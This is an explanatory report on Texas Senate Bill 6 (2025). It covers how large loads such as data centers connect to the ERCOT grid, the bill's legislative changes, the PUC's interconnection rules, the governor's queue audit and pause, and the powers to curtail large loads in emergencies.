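# Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) and the connection of large data centers to the ERCOT grid

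## Why Texas passed SB 6, who lobbied on it and what changed in the text

Texas Senate Bill 6 (SB 6) is a 2025 state law on how very large electricity users, most of them data centers and cryptocurrency mines, connect to the main Texas power grid. It governs what these customers must disclose and pay before they connect, when the grid operator can have their power cut, and what they contribute to the cost of transmission lines. The legislature set a few numbers in the law and left most of the rest to the state's utility regulator, which has been writing the rules through 2026.

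### The grid and its queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. It matches supply to demand through the day, operates the wholesale market and plans for growth, but owns no power lines. Those belong to transmission utilities such as Oncor, to cities and to customer-owned cooperatives, and a company that wants to connect a data center applies to one of them. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) oversees ERCOT and writes the rules that the utilities follow.

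SB 6 applies to "large loads," which are customers asking for a new or expanded connection that would bring total demand at one site above 75 megawatts (MW), or above a lower threshold if the PUC sets one. One megawatt can supply 250 residential customers at peak hours, according to *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026). At that rate, 75 MW would supply nearly 19,000 households. A town of that size usually grows over decades, so its utility can add lines gradually, but a data center can ask for the same amount of power in one application. The utility may then have to build substations and lines sized for that one customer, and they may have little other use if the customer never arrives. Transmission owners in ERCOT pool their costs and spread them over total demand, so other customers pay for the idle equipment, an expense the industry calls a stranded cost.

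So planners need to know which requests are real, and they often don't. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*, from the fall of 2025, reports a complaint from utilities and grid operators that developers pitch the same project at several sites, inside and outside Texas, and wait to see which is approved first. ERCOT used to leave early-stage projects out of its demand projections until the developer had made specific financial commitments. A 2023 change in state law required it to count all prospective large users without fully vetting each one, which let speculative projects into the forecasts that planners use to decide what to build.

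ERCOT's interconnection queue, the list of requests it tracks, held about 56 gigawatts (GW) in 2024. Inside Climate News put it at 189 GW in the fall of 2025, and it reached 205 GW that October. In January 2026, ERCOT (2026) counted roughly 232.5 GW, even after cancellations in December. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reported that the total had nearly doubled to 438 GW by June. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) put it at 474 GW in August, by which time Governor Greg Abbott had called for an audit of every data center in the queue. Data centers other than crypto mines made up less than half of the requested power in May 2024. By June 2026, data centers accounted for almost 90% of the queue. Oncor alone reported 650 requests totaling 273 GW, in legislative testimony described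 in Texas Policy Research's *House State Affairs Talks Data Centers and Infrastructure*.

The August queue was more than five times the ERCOT grid's record peak demand, set on July 22, 2026. Demand that day reached 91,134 MW, according to the preliminary hourly figure from ERCOT (2026). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) gives 91.1 GW, and Cobler gives a slightly higher 91,308 MW. A July heat wave broke the previous record, 85,508 MW from August 2023, on two consecutive days. Demand stayed high through August, and hourly load averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week of August 22, according to DiGangi's *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (2026).

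Very little of the queue is drawing power. By January 2026 ERCOT had approved 8,786 MW of large loads to energize, but their observed peaks, which didn't all occur at the same time, added up to only 3,977 MW. Some of that gap existed because many approved sites were still starting up. James Burke, chief executive of the generating company Vistra, also said in November 2026 that developers' speculation had inflated queues across the country "and especially in ERCOT" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

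Forecasts based on such a queue vary a good deal. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told state senators in July 2026 to expect demand of roughly 175 GW by 2032, but the long-term ERCOT forecast that DiGangi's article cites has peaks reaching only 154 GW in 2035.

### From filing to signature

State senators Phil King and Charles Schwertner wrote the bill. They began their case with an ERCOT estimate that demand would grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), they wanted to allocate transmission costs properly, protect reliability, make load forecasts credible, and have large loads share in power cuts during shortages so that households don't bear them alone.

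The last aim goes back to Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. When reserves run short, ERCOT declares an energy emergency alert and raises its level as the shortage worsens. If that isn't enough, it orders firm load shed, in which utilities cut customers off to keep the whole system from collapsing. During Uri, at least 246 people died and millions of households lost power, while some industrial sites kept it.

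The Senate passed the bill on March 19, 2025, by 31 votes to 0. The House, where Representative Ken King sponsored it, passed it with amendments on May 27 by 103 to 25, with two members present and not voting. The Senate accepted the House amendments on May 29, again by 31 to 0, according to the certified votes on the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*. Abbott signed it on June 20. A Texas bill takes effect immediately if two-thirds of all members of each chamber vote for it. In the House that means 100 of 150 members, so SB 6 had three more votes than it needed. In July, Tsveklova and Jamison (2025) told law-firm clients in *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers* that it was in force.

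### Who took part and what they wanted

Almost everyone with money at stake in SB 6 testified without taking a side. At the Senate hearing on February 27, 18 of the 20 witnesses spoke "on" the bill, the category Texas committees use for testimony that is neither for nor against, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025). They represented the Data Center Coalition (the industry's national lobby), the Texas Blockchain Council (which represents crypto miners), the data center companies Switch, Crusoe and Lancium, the state's manufacturers, its oil and gas association, electric companies, generators, and the Office of Public Utility Counsel, the state agency that represents residential and small business customers. The Sierra Club's Texas chapter testified for the bill, and a man representing himself testified against it.

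More utilities supported the bill by the House hearing on May 7. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for that day shows Oncor testifying in favor, along with the Texas Public Power Association, which represents city-owned utilities and had been neutral in February. Nobody testified against the bill. The generators Vistra, Constellation and Calpine and the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms registered as neutral without testifying.

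Neither list records arguments or shows what Switch, the manufacturers, the oil and gas producers or the consumer counsel asked for. Generators and large customers objected to the state reviewing private deals between a power plant and a data center built beside it, an arrangement known as co-location. They called the oversight excessive for a market used to trading freely and warned that it would send business elsewhere, according to The Texas Tribune. Crusoe, which is building the Stargate AI complex in Abilene, made a more specific complaint after the law passed. Its lawyers told the PUC that a new approval step could impose a 180-day delay on developers who had already invested billions and had deadlines to meet.

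The Data Center Coalition worried about uncertainty for projects already under way and about ERCOT disconnecting facilities that host systems for hospitals, emergency services and banks. Crypto miners had a different interest, because a bitcoin mine can usually shut down quickly and lose only income. The Texas Blockchain Council argues on its *Policy & Advocacy* page that such flexible loads help the grid and that policy should encourage them, and it called for a "Large Flexible Load Bill" in its 2025 platform.

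The loudest opposition came from conservative commentators. Fox News quoted several who said the bill would make Texas lose the $500 billion Stargate project, push out smaller firms and give China an advantage. Vance Ginn, an economist who served in the first Trump administration, told Fox News that the bill was "rooted in fear" and singled out its $100,000 fee and its "kill switch" for data centers. The fee pays for an initial study and is negligible for a project costing billions. The law also requires a financial commitment that could matter far more, but the legislature left its size to the PUC. The Texas Consumer Association called the version that left the Senate committee "anti-consumer" and promised to work on fixing it.

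Supporters replied mostly that the bill would give large customers certainty. Ken King said the aim was clear rules, so that these customers "know what they're getting when they get here". Phil King said that without the disclosure of duplicate projects, the state would overbuild and ordinary customers would pay higher rates. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who had made SB 6 a priority, told Fox News that he was "in lockstep with the President" on AI and that the bill would strengthen the grid that data centers need. The new requirements may be expensive for developers, but the prediction that they would leave Texas looks wrong so far. Google announced $40 billion of Texas data centers in 2025, and Maria Faconti, a lawyer who advises energy companies on ERCOT, told Inside Climate News that she didn't think SB 6 had slowed development at all.

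### What changed between February and June

*S.B. No. 6*, as King and Schwertner proposed it in February 2025, was stricter on large loads than the law Abbott signed. The table tracks six provisions. "Behind the meter" describes power from a generator on the customer's side of the utility's meter.

| Provision | February 2025 text | Signed law | Where it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum transmission charge for customers served behind the meter | A percentage of the peak demand in the customer's service agreement | None | Senate |
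| Equipment for firm load shed | Must allow utilities to have the load "remotely disconnected" | A protocol for curtailing the load, including any necessary equipment | Senate; reworded after House committee |
| Disclosure of duplicate requests | Inside or outside Texas | Inside Texas only | House committee |
| Local utility's role in co-location | Must request or consent to the deal | May object for reasonable cause | Softened in Senate; consent dropped after House committee |
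| On-site backup generation | ERCOT may order its use in an energy emergency, after reasonable notice | ERCOT may order its use, or curtailment instead, only after deploying available market services | Senate and House committee |
| Fast lane for flexible loads | None | None | House committee added it; House floor removed it |

Under the minimum charge, customers who generate most of their own power but keep a grid connection in reserve would have paid for the size of that connection, however little power they drew from it. By the time the Senate voted, King's *S.B. No. 6* had replaced the charge with a requirement that large loads contribute to the cost of connecting them and an order for the PUC to re-examine how it allocates transmission costs. The Senate Research Center's August 2025 analysis of the final bill still describes a minimum transmission rate, but the signed text doesn't contain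 one.

The word "remotely" was gone from the "kill switch" provision by March, but Inside Climate News still described a power to "remotely disconnect" data centers months after the signing. A protocol replaced it, along with a duty on the utility to confer with the customer where feasible so that they cut load in a coordinated way. The softening may be modest in practice, since the law still calls for any equipment needed to curtail the load, and utilities must have it in place before the customer connects.

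Limiting disclosure to Texas weakens the requirement more. A developer proposing the same project in Texas and two other states doesn't have to disclose the other two proposals, although out-of-state duplicates were part of the utilities' original complaint. On co-location, the February text let a utility block a deal by withholding consent, and the Senate's version let it refuse only for reasonable cause. The final law doesn't require the utility's consent, so a utility that objects must raise its objection before the PUC makes its final decision. The House committee had also wanted ERCOT to decide these cases, with an appeal to the PUC. Under the signed law, ERCOT studies them and the PUC decides.

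The February text let ERCOT order a customer to run its backup generators during an emergency. Under the signed law, ERCOT must first use the reserves and demand cuts it buys on the market, except services that respond to grid frequency, and the customer may cut its demand instead of starting its generators.

The House committee's version of the bill included a program from Representative Drew Darby that would have moved some large loads ahead of any others that hadn't yet signed a contract with their utility. A customer could qualify by having enough generation to supply its whole load in service within 180 days of connecting. It could also qualify by committing for at least ten years to cut its demand or switch to backup power whenever ERCOT asked, with financial penalties if it failed to do so. The House removed the program by amendment on May 26. The final law also omits a committee provision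 that would have let a customer keep its reserved capacity if it had made the required payment.

The evidence doesn't show whose lobbying changed the bill. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for the House committee compares the versions clause by clause but doesn't identify who sought each change, and the press accounts link none of the six changes to a request by a named group. Darby's program closely resembles what the Texas Blockchain Council was asking for, but the Tribune credits only Darby. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the group was "appreciative" of the changes made to the bill, without naming one, and added that the result didn't address all its key concerns.

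Inside Climate News comes closest to linking a change in the bill to lobbying. It reported that data center developers lobbied for 24 hours' notice before ERCOT could turn off their grid power. The link is doubtful because the February text already included 24 hours' notice for a separate program that pays large customers to cut demand voluntarily. The industry didn't get 24 hours' notice for compulsory cuts. The signed law requires only "reasonable notice" of an order to use backup generators or curtail, and sets no notice period for firm load shed.

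### Campaign money

Technology companies and their executives have since become substantial donors in Texas, which puts no limit on individual contributions. *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026) reports campaign money, not lobbying contracts, so its figures don't show what anyone spent on lobbyists for SB 6. Meta spent $1.3 million on the March 2026 state primaries, out of $65 million it has set aside for state races around the country. Elon Musk gave $500,000 to the Texas Senate Leadership Fund, a committee launched by Patrick that supports state Senate candidates. Google has given tens of thousands of dollars to both parties' caucuses in both chambers.

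Abbott received at least $1.6 million from tech executives in 2025, a small part of the $105 million his campaign held at the start of 2026. The money is only loosely linked to data centers. Joe Gebbia, an Airbnb co-founder who sits on Tesla's board, gave $1 million, and MacKenzie Price, who co-founded a network of AI-powered private schools, gave $600,000.

Meta's committee spent $495,000 on advertising for Kelly Hancock, who ran for state comptroller and lost. Of the 11 legislative candidates it backed, 10 got through their primaries and the other faced a special election. Those primaries came nearly nine months after Abbott signed SB 6, so Meta's spending on them can't explain how the bill changed. The spending is more relevant to the 2027 session, when legislators expect to take up data centers again.

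By the end of June 2026, the political operation behind Ken Paxton, the state attorney general and Republican candidate for the U.S. Senate, had taken at least $448,000 from data center interests, according to NOTUS's *Ken Paxton’s Political Operation Rakes In Data Center Donations*. NOTUS defines these interests broadly, including the oil refiner Valero because it has a data center outside San Antonio. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a data center investor, gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Paxton's Democratic opponent, James Talarico.

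## What a large load must disclose, prove and pay to get connected

### Who counts as a large load

Section 37.0561 of the Utilities Code, the part of SB 6 that governs new connections, defines a large load by its size, not its business, so a steel mill above 75 MW has the same duties as a data center. Under the signed text from the Texas Legislature, the PUC may lower that threshold but can't raise it. The threshold applies to the total load at a single site after the new or expanded connection.

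If a factory that already draws 60 MW asks for 20 MW more, the standards apply because its total would be 80 MW, even though the request itself is small. Read literally, they also apply when a 200 MW site asks for one more megawatt, but not if it requests no increase. The statute leaves open whether a charge set per megawatt would fall on the factory's full 80 MW or only on the new 20 MW.

The law adds up load within a single site, not across a company's sites, so a developer who builds two separate 74 MW data centers stays outside the standards at both. That gives developers a reason to split a 148 MW project in two, and the statute doesn't define "single site." Two buildings that share a campus and a substation would be hard to present as two sites. It's less clear whether neighboring parcels with different owners and separate substations would count as one. The PUC could define a site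 in its rules, or lower the threshold if it finds that necessary to limit stranded costs and keep the grid reliable.

It is unclear whether a site at exactly 75 MW is covered. The law applies to sites that would exceed 75 MW, but Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule the PUC proposed in March, gives the threshold for new connections as 75 MW or more.

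Some developers secure land and a grid connection so they can sell both. Under SB 6, a "successor in interest" to the original applicant is also a large load customer, so a company that buys a 300 MW request takes on the duties attached to it. The section doesn't forbid such sales or specify whether the buyer keeps the seller's place in line.

### What the statute requires

A large load customer must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar" request elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. A developer that applies at three sites must therefore disclose the other two if it will build only where approval comes first, but not if it means to build at all three. It may withhold competitively sensitive details. The duty depends on the developer's own account of its plans, and section 37.0561 sets no penalty of its own for a false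 account. The utility may share the information only with the PUC and ERCOT. ERCOT is better placed than the utility to use it, because a single utility can't see requests made to its neighbors.

Once connected, the customer must also disclose its backup generators if they can't export power to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand. For a 300 MW data center, the threshold is 150 MW of backup generation. The utility forwards the information to ERCOT, which may call on the generators in an emergency.

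The customer then pays for an initial screening study, in which the utility checks whether its lines and substations can carry the new load. The law requires a flat fee of at least $100,000, plus another fee if the customer later asks for more capacity. Any unspent money becomes a credit toward the customer's later obligations, but only at the same site.

Site control means a legal right to use the land. Ownership and leases qualify, and the PUC may accept other legal interests. The obvious candidate is an option, which lets a developer pay a small amount now for the right to buy or lease the land later. Accepting options would make it cheaper to prepare a real project, but also to file a speculative one.

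The largest potential expense is the financial commitment to the transmission equipment that the customer will need. The law lists these ways to show it:

- financial security, at a rate per megawatt that the PUC sets
- a contribution in aid of construction, which is a direct payment toward the utility's equipment
- security under an agreement to pay for major equipment or services before the customer signs its agreement for electric delivery
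- any other form the PUC accepts

The security a customer posts per megawatt is a deposit. The utility must refund it "in whole or in part", after deducting what the customer owes, when the customer reaches its planned levels of demand and keeps operating for a set period, when the customer withdraws, or when its capacity will go to someone else. The PUC decides when a utility may take reserved capacity from one customer and give it to another, and the law sets no deadline for that.

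City-owned utilities and cooperatives may add requirements of their own to all of these standards.

### How the PUC's rule changed between March and September

The PUC wrote these standards in its Project 58481, as section 25.194 of title 16 of the Texas Administrative Code. Companies disagreed early about how much money a developer should have to commit. In comments filed in October 2025, NRG Energy (2025), which owns power plants and electricity retailers in Texas, suggested refundable security of about $10,000 per MW and wanted options on land to count as site control. Schaper Energy Consulting, whose clients had more than 9 GW of large load projects in ERCOT, asked for $3,000 per MW as interim security, Inside Climate News reported. Schaper would have accepted a study fee of $150,000 to $300,000, above the statutory minimum, and an exclusive option on the land as site control. For a 300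 MW project, the two security proposals differ by $2.1 million.

The PUC held a full-day workshop with utilities, ERCOT, large customers and trade associations in January 2026 but made no final decisions there, according to *PUCT Signals Major Changes Ahead for Large Load Interconnection in Texas* (Suazo and Lahoti, 2026). On March 12, PUC chair Thomas Gleeson proposed a version with lower fees than an earlier draft and more ways for developers to show that a site was ready. Gleeson wanted the commitments to match "the commercial milestones and the development process" of these projects, according to *Texas floats plan to ease data center approvals* (Webb, 2026). The PUC took comments on the proposal until April 17.

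So the March proposal had already softened the requirements, and the PUC softened them further when it adopted the rule on September 18. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave customers longer to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The terms below come from the statute and from *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), an account of the adopted rule by the technology site Novaknown.

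| Term | SB 6 | March 2026 proposal | Rule adopted September 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial study fee | Flat, at least $100,000 | Tiered by project size | Flat $100,000 |
| Non-refundable fee on capacity | Not required | $50,000 per MW of contracted peak demand | None |
| Delay before the utility must report capacity as unused | Left to the PUC | Six months past an energization milestone | 24 months behind the energization schedule |
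| Security after that report | Refund in whole or part, after debts | 20% returned to the customer; 80% applied to debts, with any remainder offsetting the utility's rate base | Debts deducted within 60 days; balance returned |

Energization is the point at which a site, or a phase of it, can start taking power from the grid. The 24 months apply to the project's overall schedule, so a developer doesn't get another 24 months for each delayed phase. Even so, a customer can now fall four times as far behind schedule as the proposal would have allowed before its utility has to report the capacity to ERCOT.

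The March proposal would have subtracted interconnection fees and forfeited security from a utility's rate base, the investment on which regulators let it earn a return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could significantly reduce utilities' earnings. Other customers would have gained, because a smaller rate base generally means lower rates. The firm also warned data center developers of potentially significant penalties for delays in reaching their planned demand. On both points, the adopted rule favors the companies over the households and small businesses that share the cost of the grid.

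The PUC set the study fee at the lowest amount the law allows and kept the option to revisit it once it has better data on what the studies cost. The proposed tiers would have charged larger projects more, but they fit poorly with the statute's requirement of a "flat" fee. The refund terms also follow the statute more closely now, though the words "in part" probably allowed the PUC to keep some of the money.

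### What a 300 MW data center would pay and lose

Suppose a developer signs a contract for 300 MW, posts security and then withdraws while owing its utility $1 million for engineering work. Novaknown gives no per-megawatt rate for security, so this example uses NRG's suggested $10,000, for a deposit of $3 million. It also assumes that each version would treat a customer who withdraws the same as one whose capacity the utility reports as unused.

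| | March 2026 proposal | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | At least $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Non-refundable capacity fee | $15,000,000 | $0 |
| Security posted | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Security returned | $600,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total lost on withdrawal | At least $17,500,000 | $1,100,000 |

Under the proposal, the developer would have forfeited $2.4 million, of which $1 million would have settled its debt and $1.4 million would have reduced the utility's rate base. The adopted rule takes only the $1 million the developer already owed. If the developer owed nothing, withdrawing would cost it the $100,000 study fee under the adopted rule, but it would have lost $17.5 million under the proposal.

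A higher security rate would widen the gap. At $50,000 per MW, the deposit would be $15 million. The customer would have forfeited $12 million of it under the proposal, but would still lose only what it owed under the adopted rule. The $50,000 fee applied to contracted demand, so a developer who withdrew after the screening study but before signing a contract would not have owed it even under the proposal.

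### Whether the softer rule still deters speculation

A speculative request can leave the utility with stranded costs and can hold capacity that a real project needs. Financial security protects reasonably well against stranded costs, as long as the deposit covers what the utility has spent. It does much less to prevent speculative requests from holding capacity if the developer gets the balance back.

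A developer that wants one 300 MW data center might sign contracts at five sites to keep its options open. The March proposal would have charged it $75 million in capacity fees. Under the adopted rule, it would pay $500,000 in study fees and post $15 million in deposits, at $10,000 per MW. If the developer's cost of capital is 8% a year, tying up the deposits for two years would cost about $2.4 million. These costs may deter a small speculator with no backing, but a company planning to spend billions could see them as a cheap way to keep four alternatives open.

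There is a reasonable case for the softer terms. A real data center can miss its dates because a transformer arrives late or the utility hasn't finished its own line, and a six-month limit would have penalized some of those delays. Every project that signed a contract would also have paid the capacity fee, even if it went on to use all the power it reserved. But the PUC could have refunded the fee to customers who used their reserved power, which would have kept the pressure on those who didn't. It instead removed the fee and quadrupled the grace period, so it now relies mostly on site control, the disclosure of duplicate requests and ERCOT's pre-study checks to screen out speculative projects.

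Another PUC proposal could restore some of the pressure by making developers pay continuing charges for capacity they hold but don't use. According to BTW Media, it would require large loads to post security before entering ERCOT's planning studies and to start paying transmission charges once their capacity becomes available, even if the facility isn't operating yet. The PUC expected to finish the rulemaking by December.

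### Which loads enter ERCOT's forecasts

Speculative requests also inflate the forecasts behind grid planning. By June 2026, ERCOT's forecasts implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years. ERCOT called those forecasts wrong and blamed the number of data centers asking to connect prematurely (Cobler, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*).

SB 6 requires the PUC to set criteria for which large loads ERCOT includes when it models transmission needs and whether the state will have enough generation. These criteria override the 2023 requirement to consider prospective load, and they apply to loads "of any peak demand." A 74 MW data center that is exempt from the connection standards may therefore still have to meet these criteria before ERCOT includes it in its models.

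Utilities collect the evidence when customers apply, and the law gives ERCOT access to it for transmission planning. If a developer discloses that three 300 MW requests are for a single project, ERCOT can add 300 MW to its forecast instead of the 900 MW it might otherwise have counted. Site control and financial commitments also help ERCOT identify which requests have some money behind them.

It is hard to decide how much evidence of commitment to require. Doug Lewin, a Texas energy consultant, asked in Inside Climate News, "What demonstrates significant commitment?" If the test is too loose, customers pay for lines to data centers that never open, but if it's too strict, the grid may not have enough capacity for the ones that do.

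The PUC took up the criteria separately from the connection standards, in Project 58480, as section 25.370 of its rules. That project implements the statute's forecasting provision, according to an October 2025 presentation by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025). BTW Media reports that Texas has since tightened its load forecasting.

### How Batch Zero works

ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time. Each study's results depend on which other projects the engineers assume will be built nearby, so a new request or a withdrawal can make an earlier study out of date. Jeff Billo of ERCOT told Cobler that the process "really was not designed for the volume" of requests. Officials called it "lengthy and repetitive," according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

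The PUC approved a replacement process on June 18, 2026, three months before it adopted the connection standards. ERCOT will now study projects in groups, the first of which is called Batch Zero. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026) presents the change as a way to manage rapid growth in requests while keeping power reliable for homes and businesses.

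To enter the study, a project must be 75 MW or larger and meet minimum "gating" requirements, which in the PUC's March plan included showing that the site was ready. ERCOT studies all the qualifying projects together to assess their combined effect on the grid. It uses the results to determine how much capacity is available at each location in each year through 2032, then divides that capacity among the projects.

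A customer may therefore receive its power in stages. For example, a data center that asks for 300 MW might get 100 MW in 2028, 200 MW in 2030 and the full amount in 2032, as new lines come into service. Batch Zero also gives projects the option of connecting if they accept cuts in their use of grid power, known as curtailment. This option suits a bitcoin mine or a data center with its own generators better than a data center that has to run continuously.

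Speculative projects do more harm when capacity is divided this way. If a project takes 200 MW at a crowded location and is never built, other projects in the batch may have accepted later dates because of it. Under the adopted rule, the unbuilt project's utility might not have to report the unused capacity until the project is two years behind schedule.

### Abbott's directive, the audit and the pause

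On June 10, 2026, while the PUC was still working on its rules, Governor Abbott wrote to Gleeson and to Vegas at ERCOT that ordinary Texans should not pay for infrastructure that data centers make necessary. He directed the agencies to make data centers pay all of their electric infrastructure costs and to pursue cuts in residential transmission costs by July 31, Novaknown reported. SB 6 itself requires only that large loads contribute to the cost of connecting them.

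The agencies replied in July and asked for more authority. Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers* treats the PUC's response as a preview of the energy debates likely to dominate the next legislative session. The think tank, which favors limited regulation, agrees that taxpayers and ratepayers need protection but warns against rules that discourage investment.

On August 3, Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue and a pause on new data center connections during the audit. Developers had to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on nearby communities. Those who didn't could lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). The audit requires more disclosure than the legislature did, since Section 37.0561 doesn't list ownership, water use or community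 impact among a large load's required disclosures.

The pause could cost developers far more than the capacity fee of $50,000 per MW that the PUC later dropped. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). Spread evenly over that load, $15 billion is about $300,000 per MW, six times the dropped fee, or $90 million for a 300 MW data center. If the estimate is roughly right, many serious developers would have paid the fee for a faster and more certain connection.

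By August 10, the developer Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara had joined a growing group of companies that committed to Abbott's standards, and power companies had endorsed ERCOT's batch process, according to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026).

The audit's scope changed as ERCOT planned it. Abbott had asked for an audit of every data center, but in August ERCOT officials told the PUC that they would examine 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centers, and verify them before starting interconnection studies. Those projects represented about 200 GW of prospective demand, well under half of the 474 GW in the queue. Later that month, ERCOT said it might collect information from more than 400 large and medium-sized energy users (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). By mid-September, it planned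 to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

The PUC adopted its softer connection rule four days after that report, while the pause was still in effect. For a few months, Texas had made it cheaper to hold a place in the queue while stopping new data centers from connecting. Officials also warned that the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term load forecast and reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). ERCOT doesn't appear to have published the audit's findings by early December 2026.

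## When a large load can be made to cut its power use

A data center that gets through the interconnection queue can still lose its grid power during a shortage. SB 6 contains four separate powers, each covering different customers. Utility Dive summarizes the law more broadly, as giving the grid operator authority to disconnect data centers in emergencies. The table gives the terms of each power from the Texas Legislature's signed text and, for co-location, also from the PUC's July 2026 order.

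| Power | Customers covered | Trigger | Who gives the order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed protocol, 39.170(a) | Customers of any size connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial loads and critical gas facilities | Firm load shed | ERCOT orders the shed; the utility cuts the load | None in the statute |
| Backup generation order, 37.0561(e) | Large loads whose backup generators can serve at least half of on-site demand | ERCOT has used its available market services | ERCOT, through the utility | None in the statute |
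| Demand-reduction service, 39.170(b) | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | An emergency ERCOT expects, with at least 24 hours' notice | ERCOT | Yes, at a competitive price |
| Co-location conditions, 39.169 | New large loads supplied directly by an existing power plant | Set case by case; in the July order, a grid emergency | ERCOT, under the PUC's conditions | None under the July order |

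### Firm load shed

Utilities usually carry out firm load shed by switching off neighborhood circuits in rotation. A data center that takes power directly from a high-voltage transmission line isn't on one of those circuits, so it can keep running while nearby homes lose power. For new customers, Section 39.170(a) requires ERCOT to ensure that every utility serving a customer at transmission voltage has a protocol for curtailing that customer. The utility must install any equipment the protocol requires before the customer connects.

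The protocol replaced the remote disconnection in the original bill and gives utilities more choice of method. A utility could open a breaker from its control room, or it could call the data center's operators and have them reduce the load. In a coordinated cut, a data center might pause its AI training jobs while keeping its cooling and storage running. The statute ensures that the utility can cut a data center's load, but it doesn't set how far or how fast the load must fall, or require utilities to cut data centers before households.

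Critical gas facilities are exempt because cutting their power can deprive power plants of fuel. The exemption for critical industrial customers generally protects sites where an outage would endanger people on the premises. A data center that hosts computer systems for a hospital in another city probably wouldn't qualify, although the Data Center Coalition had raised that kind of case.

### Orders to use backup generators

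ERCOT can free up power before firm load shed by ordering data centers to switch to their own generators. Under section 37.0561(e), it must first set a threshold, before or during an energy emergency alert, at which it may warn customers that an order could come. ERCOT can issue the order only after deploying its market services, though it may hold back those that respond to grid frequency. These services act within seconds when a power plant fails, so using them up to cover a general shortage would leave the grid exposed to the next failure.

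A 300 MW data center that can supply itself completely frees 300 MW for other customers whether it runs its generators or cuts its load. The result is less clear if the site has only 150 MW of backup, because the law, read literally, lets it comply by starting its generators even if it keeps drawing the other 150 MW from the grid.

ERCOT must count these cuts as firm load shed when it adjusts wholesale prices. Without an adjustment, an ordered cut would reduce demand and lower prices when power is scarcest. The adjustment supports the price paid to generators, but the data center that made the cut is not compensated for it.

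DiGangi's summary of the PUC's September connection rule doesn't mention backup orders, and it is unclear whether ERCOT has set the warning threshold.

### The paid demand-reduction service

Section 39.170(b) requires the PUC to have ERCOT competitively buy demand reductions from large loads. ERCOT would call on the sellers when it expected an emergency and give them at least 24 hours' notice. They would then have to keep their demand down until the energy emergency alert ended or ERCOT could safely let them resume normal use. The PUC's rules must also specify when ERCOT may use the service during extreme weather.

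A customer can't join the service if ERCOT determines that it already cuts its use in response to wholesale prices, or if it takes part in another reliability service. The price rule keeps ERCOT from paying for cuts that would have happened anyway. It also excludes the customers who find it easiest to cut, so ERCOT has to recruit data centers that normally run through high prices and may ask for a lot of money to stop. A customer that cuts power only to reduce its transmission charges isn't responding to the wholesale price, so the bill's text doesn't clearly exclude it.

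The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) opened Project 58482 to write the rules. By October 2025, its staff had asked for comments on which decisions the PUC should make and which to leave to ERCOT's stakeholder process, according to a PUC presentation. The PUC doesn't appear to have adopted a rule by early December 2026, and the statute sets no deadline for one.

### Review of co-location with existing plants

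When a data center contracts for the output of an existing power plant next door, the rest of the grid can lose that output. Section 39.169 therefore requires a review of any new "net metering arrangement" between a large load and an existing plant. Under such an arrangement, the plant and the data center share a connection, and the meter records only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center consumes.

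The review covers only plants registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators as of September 1, 2025. ERCOT later added batteries to its list of these facilities, according to its *Revised Notice of Proposed Net Metering Arrangement Form* (2026). The law exempts a plant whose original registration included a co-located large load, and a plant that the data center's parent company already majority-owned on January 1, 2025.

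The enacted text does not exempt deals signed before September 1, 2025, from the review, nor does it exempt Stargate in Abilene by name. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* reports that Representative Ken King told the House the review wouldn't apply to either, but a developer who relied on his statement alone would be taking a risk.

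The plant's owner starts the process by notifying ERCOT, which has 120 days to study the effect on the grid once it has all the information it needs. The PUC then has 60 days to approve the deal, deny it or attach conditions. If the PUC misses its deadline, the deal goes ahead as proposed.

One condition is mandatory. If the plant made dispatchable capacity (power that ERCOT can call on when needed) available to the grid before the deal, it must still be able to provide at least that much when ERCOT directs it to ahead of an expected emergency. A 500 MW gas plant that serves a 300 MW data center would have to be ready to send all 500 MW to the grid. If ERCOT called for all of it, the data center would have to shut down or use another source. The PUC may also require the customer to cut its load during certain events, or set conditions that protect other customers from paying for transmission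 lines that the deal leaves underused. It must review any condition with no end date at least every five years.

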